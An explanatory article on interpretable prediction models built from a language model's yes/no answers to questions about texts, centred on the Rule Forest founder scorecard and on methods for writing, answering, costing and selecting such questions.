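# Transparent models built on yes/no questions that language models answer

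## What these models are and how they are put together

Some prediction models take as inputs a language model's yes/no answers to plain-language questions about a text. For example, to estimate whether a hospital patient will be readmitted within thirty days, a language model reads the doctor's note and answers a fixed list of questions such as "Does the note mention heart failure?" A much smaller model, short enough to print on an index card, then turns the answers into a probability. Researchers have used the method to predict hospital readmissions, the success of start-up founders, the star ratings of restaurant reviews and the brain's response to spoken stories. They want people to be able to inspect the basis for predictions made from free text.

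A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, reserve the term "large language model" for networks with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People mostly use these networks by giving them a piece of text, called a prompt, to continue. Here the prompt contains the note and one question, and the continuation is a single word.

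### The questions, the answering model and the top model

In machine learning, a feature is a number that describes one aspect of an input. A question feature is one whose value is a language model's answer to a fixed question about the text. A doctor, an investor or another language model may write the list of questions.

The answering model is the language model that reads the texts. It fills a table with one row per text and one column per question, using hard answers: 1 for yes and 0 for no. Five thousand notes and forty questions make 200,000 cells, and in the simplest arrangement each cell requires one call to the model. Some systems instead store soft answers, numbers between 0 and 1 that usually give the probability the answering model assigns to "yes".

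The top model uses only this table, not the text. To fit it, an analyst applies a standard statistical procedure to past cases with known outcomes to find the rule that best links the rows to the outcomes. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, divide their system the same way and call the parts concept generation, concept measurement and prediction layer. They also point out that the finished model's weights show what matters across the whole dataset, while the answers for one text, with the snippets that support them, show why that text got its prediction.

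A person can read the questions and the top model in full, but nobody can trace how the answering model's billions of parameters turned a note into a "yes". McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) concede in *CHiLL*, an early application to clinical notes, that the inference of the features "remains opaque". A reader can still check single answers against the text. Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Rule Forest*, their work on start-up founders, where a reader can compare any answer with the founder's profile. Some of their questions are easy to check this way ("Is the founder based in California?"), but others, such as whether the founder has "a strong personal brand", require the reader's own judgement.

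### From answers to a prediction

The commonest top model is logistic regression. It multiplies each answer by a weight, adds the products to a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the answers, w₁ to wₖ are the weights, and b is the intercept, which is a text's score when every answer is "no". A score of zero gives a probability of 50%. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) uses this form with questions like "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?"

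A long list of questions defeats the purpose, because nobody can take in several hundred weights, many of them on near-duplicates. Analysts therefore add a sparsity penalty, a charge for every weight that differs from zero. The elastic net, a common choice, adds two terms to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises:

λ₁(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) + λ₂(w₁² + … + wₖ²)

The penalty's absolute values push weak weights to exactly zero, so their questions drop out of the model. The squares shrink the remaining weights and let overlapping questions share weight. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used this penalty in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* to cut 674 questions about spoken stories to 29. But a short list isn't necessarily trustworthy. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interpretable machine learning* that nobody should interpret the coefficients if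 small changes in the data alter which features remain.

A scorecard is simpler still. Griffin and colleagues make each of N questions worth one point and predict success when a founder scores at least T points. Only 1.9% of the founders in their data built a very large company, so there were few successes from which to estimate a separate weight for each question. Equal weights did as well as fitted weights, within noise.

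In a decision tree, the answer to one question determines which question comes next. The usual algorithm starts at the top, tries every feature, and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. It repeats this search within each resulting group until a stopping rule applies. Each end point, or leaf, predicts the majority outcome of the training cases that reached it. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model's replies to prompts to make the splits.

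Papers in this field often compare models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts hospital readmission, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC measures only ranking, a model with a high AUC can still overstate every patient's risk.

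### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital fits a logistic regression to three questions about each discharge note. All the numbers here are invented. The intercept is −1.5, and the weights are:

- Does the patient have heart failure? +1.2
- Does the patient live alone? +0.8
- Does the patient have a booked follow-up appointment? −0.7

For one patient, the answers are yes, yes and no. The score is −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.5, which gives a readmission probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. The table compares this result with the three obtained by changing a single answer.

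| Heart failure | Lives alone | Follow-up booked | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 | 62% |
| yes | yes | yes | −0.2 | 45% |
| yes | no | no | −0.3 | 43% |
| no | yes | no | −0.7 | 33% |

Anyone can redo the sum with a calculator. Each weight also has a fixed meaning. For example, a "yes" on the follow-up question multiplies the odds of readmission by e^(−0.7), or about one half, whatever the other two answers are. A clinician who finds that implausible can see which weight to question.

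But a single wrong answer can change a decision. If the hospital telephones every patient whose risk exceeds 50%, this patient gets a call, but would not get one if any one of the three answers flipped. Suppose the appointment does exist, but the note records it in an abbreviation that the answering model misreads. The calculation runs as usual, and the estimate is 17 points too high. A 0 can also mean either that something is false or that the text never mentions it, because the prompt that Griffin and colleagues use allows only YES or NO, with no option for missing information. Allowing answers between 0 and 1 would reduce the error but not remove it. With 0.5 in the follow-up column, the model gives 54%.

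### Why not count words, or use embeddings?

Before language models could answer such questions, people who wanted a readable model of text mostly counted words. In a bag-of-words model, every word in the vocabulary is a feature, and a linear model gives each word a weight. *TF-IDF*, a common refinement, gives less weight to words that occur in many documents. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses this design for its transparency and accepts the limitation that nothing learned about one word carries over to another. For example, a weight on "cardiomegaly" has no effect on a medical note that contains "enlarged heart" instead.

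Word counts also lose word order, so the "good" in "not good" counts like any other. Adding short phrases as features partly fixes this, but the number of possible phrases grows rapidly with their length. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹² three-word phrases. In one of their datasets, of sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occurred only once, too rarely to estimate a weight for each.

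The accurate alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. BERT, a language model from 2018, produces 768 numbers per text, none of which has a meaning that a person could look up. Singh and colleagues measured how much less accurate a readable model is. On the financial news, a BERT model trained further on the task classified 98.0% of sentences correctly, against 85.0% for a linear model on word and phrase counts. On film reviews, the figures were 87.5% and 75.0%. For the emotions in tweets, the gap was under five percentage points, so the loss of accuracy varies a good deal with the task.

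With question features, a single column for "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" can cover every phrasing of that finding, and readers can tell from the question what the column means. These advantages don't always make a model more accurate. In clinical tests by McInerney and colleagues, a model using 30,000 word features predicted better than one using at most 105 questions.

Some designs use a language model only to build the predictive model, not to run it, and the whole result stays readable. Singh and colleagues use one during fitting to work out weights for words and phrases, and the finished model is a dictionary of phrases and coefficients. It reached 92.8% on the financial news. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for studying genetic sequences, uses a language model to write some of its features as a few lines of code each, which a biologist can read and run. A question-based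 model needs the language model, or a smaller network trained to imitate it, for every new text, but it can use features that nobody knows how to write as code or as a list of phrases.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two ways to understand a model. In model-based interpretability, the analyst restricts the model's form in advance so that people can read it directly. In post hoc interpretability, the analyst takes a finished model, however complicated, and tries to work out what it learned.

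Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a black box model after the fact is unsafe when the stakes are high. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation used alongside the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Even when its outputs match the model's, it may reach them in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS did not depend on race except through those correlations.

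This objection does not apply to the top model in a question-based system, because the sum in the readmission example is the computation itself, not a second model's approximation of it. The objection does apply to the answering model. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary, and a commercial language model is usually both. People disagree about whether the combined system should still be called "interpretable".

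Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, but her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. The table of answers converts raw text into such data, so her argument applies here only to the extent that the answers are correct.

### Where the idea came from

The general scheme is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-readable concepts and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the scheme and wrote it as f(g(x)). In the paper's main example, x is a knee x-ray, g predicts ten clinical concepts from it, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and f predicts a grade of arthritis from those concepts. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task, where the model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grade points, against 0.441 for an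 ordinary network. It reduced accuracy slightly on a second task with 200 bird species, where the model misidentified 19.9% of birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

The design also lets a user intervene. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that concept and watch the grade change. Koh and colleagues caution that corrections are meaningful only if the predicted concepts match the real ones, and that they show how the model behaves, not how the world does. In the readmission example, the weight of −0.7 is no evidence that booking an appointment would halve a patient's odds of return. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) raised early doubts about whether concepts match their names, reporting that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

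Models with a bottleneck of human-specified concepts go back to at least 2009, but neural networks without one soon proved more accurate. The 2020 version still needed people to label every concept in the training data, and language models gradually removed this need. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write the concepts for an image classifier. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that GPT-3 models could extract facts from clinical notes with few or no worked examples. Without any examples, the system correctly expanded 86% of ambiguous medical abbreviations, compared with 71% for an earlier model trained on millions of notes.

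It was a small further step to make the question itself the feature, as McInerney and colleagues, Ludan and colleagues and Morris and colleagues did in 2023, and Benara and colleagues and Feng and colleagues did in 2024. Three of these five papers share a co-author, Chandan Singh, who was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley in 2019 and later at Microsoft Research. Vinamra Benara and Ion Stoica worked on the embedding paper at Berkeley. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) drops the written questions and has a network learn its own concept dimensions in its inner layers, so readers no longer have a plain description of what each column is supposed to mean.

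## Writing the questions, collecting the answers and adding them up

Rule Forest, the scorecard for start-up founders, is the simplest example of the whole procedure, and Griffin and colleagues have published its prompts, code and anonymised data. The details below come from the November 2026 version.

The dataset contains 9,192 short profiles of founders whose American companies started between 2010 and 2016. A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and had no sale, public listing or substantial further funding within eight years. Someone who sold a company for $100 million fits neither definition.

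Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Vela Research, which appears to be the research arm of Vela Partners, a venture capital firm (Vela Partners, *New AI agent for venture capital*, 2024). Another of the firm's press releases, *World's First Product-Led and AI-Powered VC Firm Comes Out of Stealth*, lists Yigit Ihlamur, one of the five, as its co-founder and general partner. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in tools of this kind.

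### Where the questions come from

An expert can write the questions from experience. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) drew on their earlier studies of research impact to choose traits such as rigour, novelty and replicability. A language model judged the abstracts of Czech research articles on each trait, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how a jury of experts had graded the articles. Experts have a reason for each question before anyone looks at the data, but they are expensive and rarely write more than a few dozen questions.

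A language model can also write questions from a description of the task, without seeing any data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *AUTOCT*, a system that predicts the results of clinical trials. They say that features obtained from a description alone tend to be generic, so they also show the model individual trials with known results, three positive and three negative, and ask which factors contributed to each result. The system merges the two lists.

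Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) measured what a language model gains from seeing data when it proposes features, in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*. Their texts came from an online forum where people post an opinion and give credit to any reply that changes their mind. GPT-5.4 proposed 16 features from a description of the task alone, but these overlapped so much that they carried about as much information as four unrelated features. Sixteen features from a procedure that had the model compare pairs of texts carried as much information as six to eight unrelated features.

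The extra variety made little measurable difference to the predictions. The task was to pick which of two replies had changed the reader's mind, so guessing gives 50%. Features from the description alone scored 61.3%, features from a sample of the debates 59.9%, and features from the pairwise comparisons 62.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three percentage points. Reply length alone scored 59.3%.

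In experiments by Balek and colleagues, the researchers' own expert questions did about as well as questions GPT-4o generated from a description of the dataset and 40 sample rows. Models built on the researchers' questions predicted the jury's grade, one of five, correctly for 35.5% of articles, against 33% for models built on GPT-4o's questions. On a second task, predicting whether an article on coronaviruses would be cited more than the median, the figures were 59.7% and 59%. These results don't isolate the effect of the questions, because Llama 2, an older model, answered the researchers' questions and GPT-4o-mini answered the others.

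Griffin and colleagues started from labelled examples. They showed GPT-4o-mini 20 founder profiles at a time, ten successful and ten unsuccessful where possible, and asked for ten objective, specific yes/no questions. Twenty-five such prompts produced 240 usable questions. Many were near-duplicates, so they converted each question to an embedding and removed those that were very similar in meaning to another, which left 62. On average, the answers to two of the remaining questions differed for about 40% of founders, so the questions were not paraphrases of one another.

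### Keeping the question-writing texts out of the test

Questions written from labelled examples already reflect those examples' outcomes, so testing the model on the same examples will overstate how well it performs.

Suppose a prompt contains ten successful and ten unsuccessful founders, and a question is unrelated to success, so each answer has a 50% chance of matching the founder's outcome. The chance of at least 15 matches out of 20 is about 2%, so about five of 240 such questions would reach 15 by luck. A language model that can see the outcomes will produce more of these flukes, because it looks for whatever separates the two groups. If two of the ten successful founders once worked in Norway, the model may well write a question about Norway, which would look useful on those 20 founders but wouldn't help predict whether new founders succeed.

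Griffin and colleagues therefore divided the founders into three groups:

- 497 founders, used only to write questions
- 491 founders, used only to discard weak questions
- 8,204 founders, used to build and test the scorecard

The two small groups include extra successful founders, because a prompt or a screening test with almost no successes would provide little information. The large group keeps the realistic success rate of 1.9%, or 158 successful founders.

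Within the large group, they used cross-validation. They split the founders into ten parts, built the scorecard on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They then did the same with nine other random splits, for a total of 100 tests. Every choice that depends on outcomes, such as which questions to keep, used only the nine training parts. The question writing stayed outside the cross-validation, because new questions for every split would have required new answers.

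Texts written too late can also reveal the outcome. The founder profiles contain only information available when investors made their decision. Liu and colleagues let their system search medical literature but block any article published after the trial in question began, since it might report the result.

Even with both precautions, the questions are still written with hindsight. An investor in the 2020s has some idea which kinds of company founded in 2010 became enormous, and a language model's training data contains some of the same information. Only a test on founders whose outcomes nobody yet knows would rule out hindsight.

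### One question per call, or many

Griffin and colleagues call the language model separately for each founder and each question. The alternative is to list several questions in one prompt, so that the text goes to the model once instead of dozens of times. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) collects all ten answers in one call.

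Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how much accuracy is lost when one prompt contains several coding tasks. They gave eight commercial models 3,962 tweets that trained assistants had already coded, and varied the number of tasks per prompt. With ten tasks, every model except GPT-5-nano, the weakest, stayed within 2.2 percentage points of its accuracy with one. With 25, GPT-5-nano lost 15.5 points and the other seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1. The researchers also padded a prompt containing four tasks with background text until it was as long as the one with 25. Accuracy did not fall, so the loss was caused by the number of tasks, not the length of the prompt.

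A language model's answer to one question can change its answer to the next, because each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect in 22 open models. Each conversation contained a question such as "Is chess a sport?", an answer that Armstrong had fixed as yes or no, and then a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" Changing the fixed answer shifted the model's answer to the second question, towards the fixed answer in some pairs of questions and away from it in others.

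If the same thing happens in a list of answers about a founder, one misreading can change several columns in the same row. That would hurt a scorecard more than scattered errors, because a scorecard counts each yes as separate evidence. Armstrong's questions were about general subjects and partly matters of opinion, so the effect may be weaker when the answer is in a supplied text. An analyst who wants the savings can put ten questions in each call, ask a sample of them again one at a time, and compare the answers.

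One call can also include many texts. In tests by Pipal and colleagues, six of the eight models lost less than two points with 100 tweets per prompt. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one text per call was not the most accurate choice in more than half of the set-ups tested. Including several texts in a prompt may help a model judge the boundary between categories. But tweets are short, so these results may not hold for batches of hospital notes.

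### Hard answers, soft answers and missing information

To get a soft answer instead of a plain 1 or 0, the analyst looks at the probabilities the model assigned to its possible next words, adds up those for the different spellings of "yes" and of "no", and calculates

soft answer = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.30 to "no" and the rest to other words, the soft answer is 0.67. Armstrong uses the same two sums on a different scale, log P(yes) − log P(no), which is 0.69 in this example. Zero on that scale means the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability.

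Soft answers keep the difference between a confident yes and a marginal one, which hard answers lose. But they make the model harder to read, because a reader can check "yes, the founder has a PhD" against the profile but can't check 0.67. Some commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities. Rule Forest uses hard answers, and a scorecard practically requires them, because "at least six of these eight are true" has no obvious meaning for fractions.

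For properties that come in degrees, a fixed set of grades works better than a forced yes or no. Balek and colleagues had the model rate rigour and novelty as low, medium or high. Griffin and colleagues suggest something similar for traits such as how risky a founder's market is. They would use the training data to choose a cut-off, so that the result can still be included in a count.

The analyst also has to decide what to do when a reply is unusable or the text doesn't answer the question. Balek and colleagues removed two of 3,000 articles because the model had returned values outside the permitted list. Rule Forest counts every reply except YES as NO. Only 0.1% of its replies were unreadable, so the rule matters mainly when the text doesn't contain the answer. This is fairly harmless for founders, because someone with a PhD from a famous university usually mentions it, and a missing fact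 adds no point.

The rule is riskier where "no" is itself informative, as when a medical note records that a patient does not smoke. One remedy is to allow a third reply, "not stated", and to store each question as two columns:

| Reply | "Text says yes" | "Text says no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 1 |
| Not stated | 0 | 0 |

The top model can then give the two columns different weights. However, this doubles the number of weights to estimate, which is a serious drawback when there are few positive cases.

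### Long texts

Founder profiles fit in any prompt, but hospital records and legal files may not, and even when they fit, long inputs can reduce accuracy. Arnaudo and colleagues cite earlier research that found this and saw signs of it themselves. They generated 200 job application letters with 16 known characteristics built in and gave GPT-5.4 all the letters at once. Its list of features captured only 13 of the 16.

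The usual remedy is chunking, in which the analyst cuts the text into passages, asks the question about each one, and combines the answers. The passages should overlap a little, so that a phrase such as "denies chest pain" appears whole in at least one of them. For a question such as "Does the record mention a fall?", the natural rule is to count a yes for any passage as a yes for the whole text.

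That rule also accumulates errors. If the model wrongly answers yes for 2% of passages, and the errors are independent, a record of ten passages gets a false yes with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Longer records would then appear to contain more of whatever the questions ask about. The rule also fails for questions about the text as a whole, such as whether a patient's condition improved during the stay, because the answer may not be in any single passage. For these questions, the analyst can have the model extract the relevant sentences from each passage and then ask the question about the extracts.

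### What the answers cost

Griffin and colleagues discarded 12 of the 62 founder questions after trying them on the 491 screening founders. Asking the remaining 50 one per call requires 50 × 8,204 = 410,200 calls.

The researchers report that this step costs about $21 and takes about 67 hours if the calls run one after another. That is 0.59 seconds per call, a plausible time for a one-word reply. At that speed, asking the model directly whether each founder will succeed, which needs only one call per founder, would take 1.3 hours, consistent with the reported one to two hours.

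The $21 price is also consistent. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens, so $21 buys 140 million tokens, or about 340 per call, which is about right for a short profile, a question and some instructions. Each answer costs roughly 0.005 cents.

Removing duplicates early saves money and time. Answering the other 178 of the original 240 questions would have taken another 1.46 million calls, at a cost of about $75, and ten days if the calls ran one at a time. In practice the wait could be shorter, because the calls don't depend on each other and many can run at once.

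The cost grows with the length of the text. At the same price, 40 questions about 5,000 hospital notes of 3,000 tokens each would cost about $90, or about $9 with ten questions per call. Providers may also charge less if the answers can wait. Balek and colleagues paid half price by agreeing to wait up to 24 hours, and their automatic features cost between $0.72 and $3.26 per dataset. They also ran Llama 2 on their own hardware, which keeps confidential text in-house but can be slow. They measured 5.9 seconds per answer on a gaming graphics card, and at that speed their 310,000 answers would take three weeks.

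### Choosing the questions and counting the votes

Rule Forest now has a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each founder and a column for each question. The next step is to find questions that are each useful and do not repeat one another.

To find repetition, Griffin and colleagues compare columns by their Hamming distance, which is the share of founders for whom two questions have different answers:

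d(a, b) = (number of founders with aᵢ ≠ bᵢ) / n

If the answers to two questions differ for fewer than 15% of founders, only the question with the higher precision is kept, where precision is the share of founders with a "yes" who succeeded. Removing duplicates matters more for a count than for a fitted model, because a count would include the same trait three times if it had three versions of one question, whereas a regression could divide a single weight among them.

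The filter can wrongly remove questions that rarely get a yes. If one question is true of 3% of founders and another of 4%, their answers differ for at most 7% of founders, even if no founder has both traits, so the filter deletes one as a duplicate. This is a weakness because rare traits are often the most useful for identifying exceptional founders. It also complicates the experiment with expert questions described below.

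The remaining questions are then ranked by F0.5, a score that combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of all successful founders that the question picks out:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. A precision of 0.103 with a recall of 0.080 scores 0.097, but swapping the two numbers lowers the score to 0.084. The researchers chose this measure because every name on a shortlist takes up an investor's time.

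Cross-validation chooses N, the number of top-ranked questions to keep, and T, the number of yeses a founder needs. The median choice was eight questions and a threshold of six, and although the numbers varied between tests, the threshold stayed close to three quarters of the questions. One scorecard in the paper contains these eight questions, in shortened form:

- Strong personal brand or media recognition?
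- Experience in venture capital?
- Served on a large company's advisory board?
- Founded several companies?
- Held a top executive post at an earlier start-up?
- Advanced degree from a top university?
- Expert in the start-up's field?
- Mainly technical background?

One founder, with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience, got a yes on every question except the last. That made seven yeses, above the threshold of six, so the scorecard flagged this person, whose company later passed the $500 million mark.

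### How well the founder scorecard works

Griffin and colleagues compared the equal-vote scorecard with several alternatives on the same 8,204 founders. One was the elastic net, the penalised logistic regression described earlier, fitted to the same answers. Another was direct prompting, in which they asked a language model whether each founder would succeed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
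|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| Fitted weights (elastic net) | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Direct prompting, o3 with four examples | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.088 |
| Direct prompting, GPT-4o-mini without examples | 0.079 | 0.139 | 0.087 |
| Hand-built keyword features | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.066 |
| Embeddings with boosted trees | 0.121 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| Equal votes with eight expert questions | 0.164 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

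The equal-vote scorecard produces a shortlist of about 120 founders, of whom about 13 succeeded. An investor who picked profiles at random would have to read about 660 to find as many. But the shortlist misses the other 145 successful founders. The embedding model has higher precision but finds only about two of the 158 successes.

The difference between equal votes and fitted weights is −0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.032 to +0.035, so either method could be a third better than the other. The lead over o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is also too small to distinguish from chance. Stronger language models have appeared since, so these figures are a poor guide to what direct prompting could achieve now.

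The choice of model to write the questions made a larger difference. The scorecard's F0.5 was 0.079 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 0.048 when GPT-5.2 did, half the score with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, but it produced far fewer distinct questions. Griffin and colleagues warn that running the process again with a different prompt or setting could yield different questions, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

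For the last row of the table, a general partner at an early-stage venture firm wrote eight questions, which replaced eight of the model's. One was whether the founder had already sold a start-up for more than $50 million. Precision rose from about one in ten to about one in six. This is the most promising result in the paper, but the interval for the gain runs from −0.007 to +0.135, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also changed both the questions and the filter that removes duplicates. Three of the expert questions were true of only 1–4% of founders, and the usual filter would have treated them as copies of some of the strongest existing questions. The researchers therefore lowered its threshold from 0.15 to 0.01 for this test, which left 47 to 49 questions to choose from instead of 21 to 24.

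On other datasets, the advantage over direct prompting depends on the task. Butler and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten questions in a single pass, before the iterative refinement that is their main subject, and fitted a logistic regression to the answers. When assessing credit risk from credit reports, this model was right 65.3% of the time, against 50.7% for the same language model asked directly, which called most applicants risky. When sorting news stories into four topics, direct prompting was right 89.7% of the time, against 82.7% for the regression. A language model can sort news stories using just the topic names, so the questions only lose information, whereas it cannot reliably predict which borrowers will default. Each test set had only about 100 cases.

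Question features don't always beat word counts. Balek and colleagues sorted bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request and got 59% right with automatic features, compared with 77% with word counts. About twenty general features can't separate 77 closely related requests, many of which differ by a single word.

### Why counting can match weighting

Some questions are surely better than others, but a short calculation shows that a few successes are poor evidence of how much the questions differ, which is a reason to give them all the same weight.

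Suppose the true answer to a question is yes for 40% of successful founders and 20% of the others. Taken alone, its correct weight in a logistic regression is

ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.98

When failures are plentiful, nearly all the uncertainty in this weight comes from the successes. With n of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is about

√(1/(0.4n) + 1/(0.6n))

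For 15 successes this comes to 0.53, so the estimate could easily fall between −0.1 and 2.0. For 158 successes it is 0.16, and the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.3. With only 15 successes, an analyst can't tell a strong question from a mediocre one and may give a good question a negative weight.

Equal weights are biased, meaning that they are wrong by the same amount in every sample. But they have no variance, as *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) explains, because nobody estimates them from data. Variance is the error that changes from sample to sample when weights are estimated. According to *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), equal weights work better than estimated ones when the estimation error is larger than the true differences in importance.

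Psychologists were already debating the use of simple weights in the first half of the twentieth century. The best-known case for them is Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes called a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and defended "improper" models, which use simpler weights. The statistician Howard Wainer claimed that equal weights help in almost any circumstance, but his critics Pruzek and Frederick thought the circumstances were very limited.

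Griffin and colleagues tested the explanation by removing successful founders from their data. At the real success rate of 1.9%, the equal vote scored 0.088 with the fewest successes and 0.096 with all 158, while the elastic net rose from 0.043 to 0.092. At an artificial success rate of 5%, the elastic net caught up with the vote at about 100 successes. The vote's advantage therefore comes mainly from the small number of successes to learn from, and a low success rate matters mostly because it reduces that number.

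The elastic net's penalty is supposed to control estimation error, but it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards each other. When data are scarce, the questions it drops vary from sample to sample. With 15 successes, two elastic nets fitted to different parts of the data shared only 13% of their questions on average, compared with 51% for two equal-vote scorecards. Even 51% is low for a model whose main attraction is that people can read it. The vote's questions and threshold still vary with the sample because they are chosen using the outcomes, even though its weights are not estimated.

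The researchers repeated the comparison on Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. They took 5,000 loan requests and tried to predict which ones would fail to attract enough lenders; 4.4% failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions. Fitted weights did slightly better than equal votes on the full data. As the researchers removed failed requests, equal votes began to do better, and they continued to do better at every lower failure rate tested. The gaps were small, and the researchers present the result only as a qualitative replication. They recommend equal votes when there are no more than a few dozen positive cases to learn from, but acknowledge that this method gives weaker questions as much weight as the rest.

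## Searching for better questions while the model is fitted

Rule Forest's list of 240 questions was complete before Griffin and colleagues fitted a scorecard, so the fitting step could not add anything that matters for founders but was missing from the list. Every fixed list has this weakness, because the possible questions are endless. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a question for a readmission model could be whether the patient smokes now, has quit, or uses any addictive substance, and each version produces a different column of answers.

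A longer list of questions leaves fewer gaps but costs more. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that asking 476 questions about each of the 560,000 training texts in the DBpedia dataset, one per call, would take 266,560,000 calls. At the founder study's price of roughly 0.005 cents per answer, those calls would cost about $13,000. The open model they tried took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts, so labeling all 560,000 at that speed would take nearly seven months. They instead score how similar each concept's embedding is to the text's, which takes 1.6 hours. But these scores, like soft answers, are hard to check against the text.

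Other systems use fewer questions and try to choose better ones. They fit a model with a handful of questions, identify what it fails to explain, and use that to write the next questions.

### Writing questions about the model's mistakes

Ludan and colleagues call their system a Text Bottleneck Model. It resembles boosting, a statistical technique that builds each new component to handle the cases that earlier ones got wrong. The system's questions allow several answers, which it converts to numbers, usually +1, −1 or 0.

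Suppose a model predicts restaurants' star ratings from reviews, using only questions about food and atmosphere. One review praises both but complains about a short menu, and gives three stars. Another praises everything and gives five. Both reviews have the same row of answers, so any top model would predict the same rating for them. A question about the variety of the menu would get a different answer for each review.

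For each training text, the system finds the ten texts with the most similar answers and averages the prediction error over that group. It puts the 20 texts with the highest average error into a prompt, along with their correct labels and the questions already in use. GPT-4 writes a new question, the wording is tidied using a second prompt, and GPT-4 then answers the question for the training texts. The system keeps the question if it improves the score on 100 randomly chosen training texts by more than a set margin. It repeats this process 30 times.

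Ludan and colleagues tested the system on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 training texts each. On three sentiment classification tasks, it was right 89.6% of the time on average, against 90.0% for GPT-3.5 trained further on the same task. On six other tasks, it averaged 74.5%, against 82.3% for GPT-3.5. The gap was widest for fake news, at 75.5% against 95.0%. The researchers suspect this is because some judgements about fake news depend on one another. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when somebody made it, and a sum of separate answers can't express that.

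When the researchers inspected the questions, they judged 25% redundant and found that 15% roughly restated the task. In five repeated runs on restaurant reviews, the mean squared error ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two best runs both included questions that roughly restated the task, such as one about "Overall Restaurant Quality", which is almost the star rating itself. A search that rewards only accuracy will favour such questions, although they explain very little.

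The system can also overfit. With only 50 training texts, its performance on new reviews peaked at about five questions and then fell, as it began to accept very specific ones such as "Menu Misrepresentation". The test for accepting a question does little to prevent this, because the 100 texts come from the same training set as the examples in the prompt.

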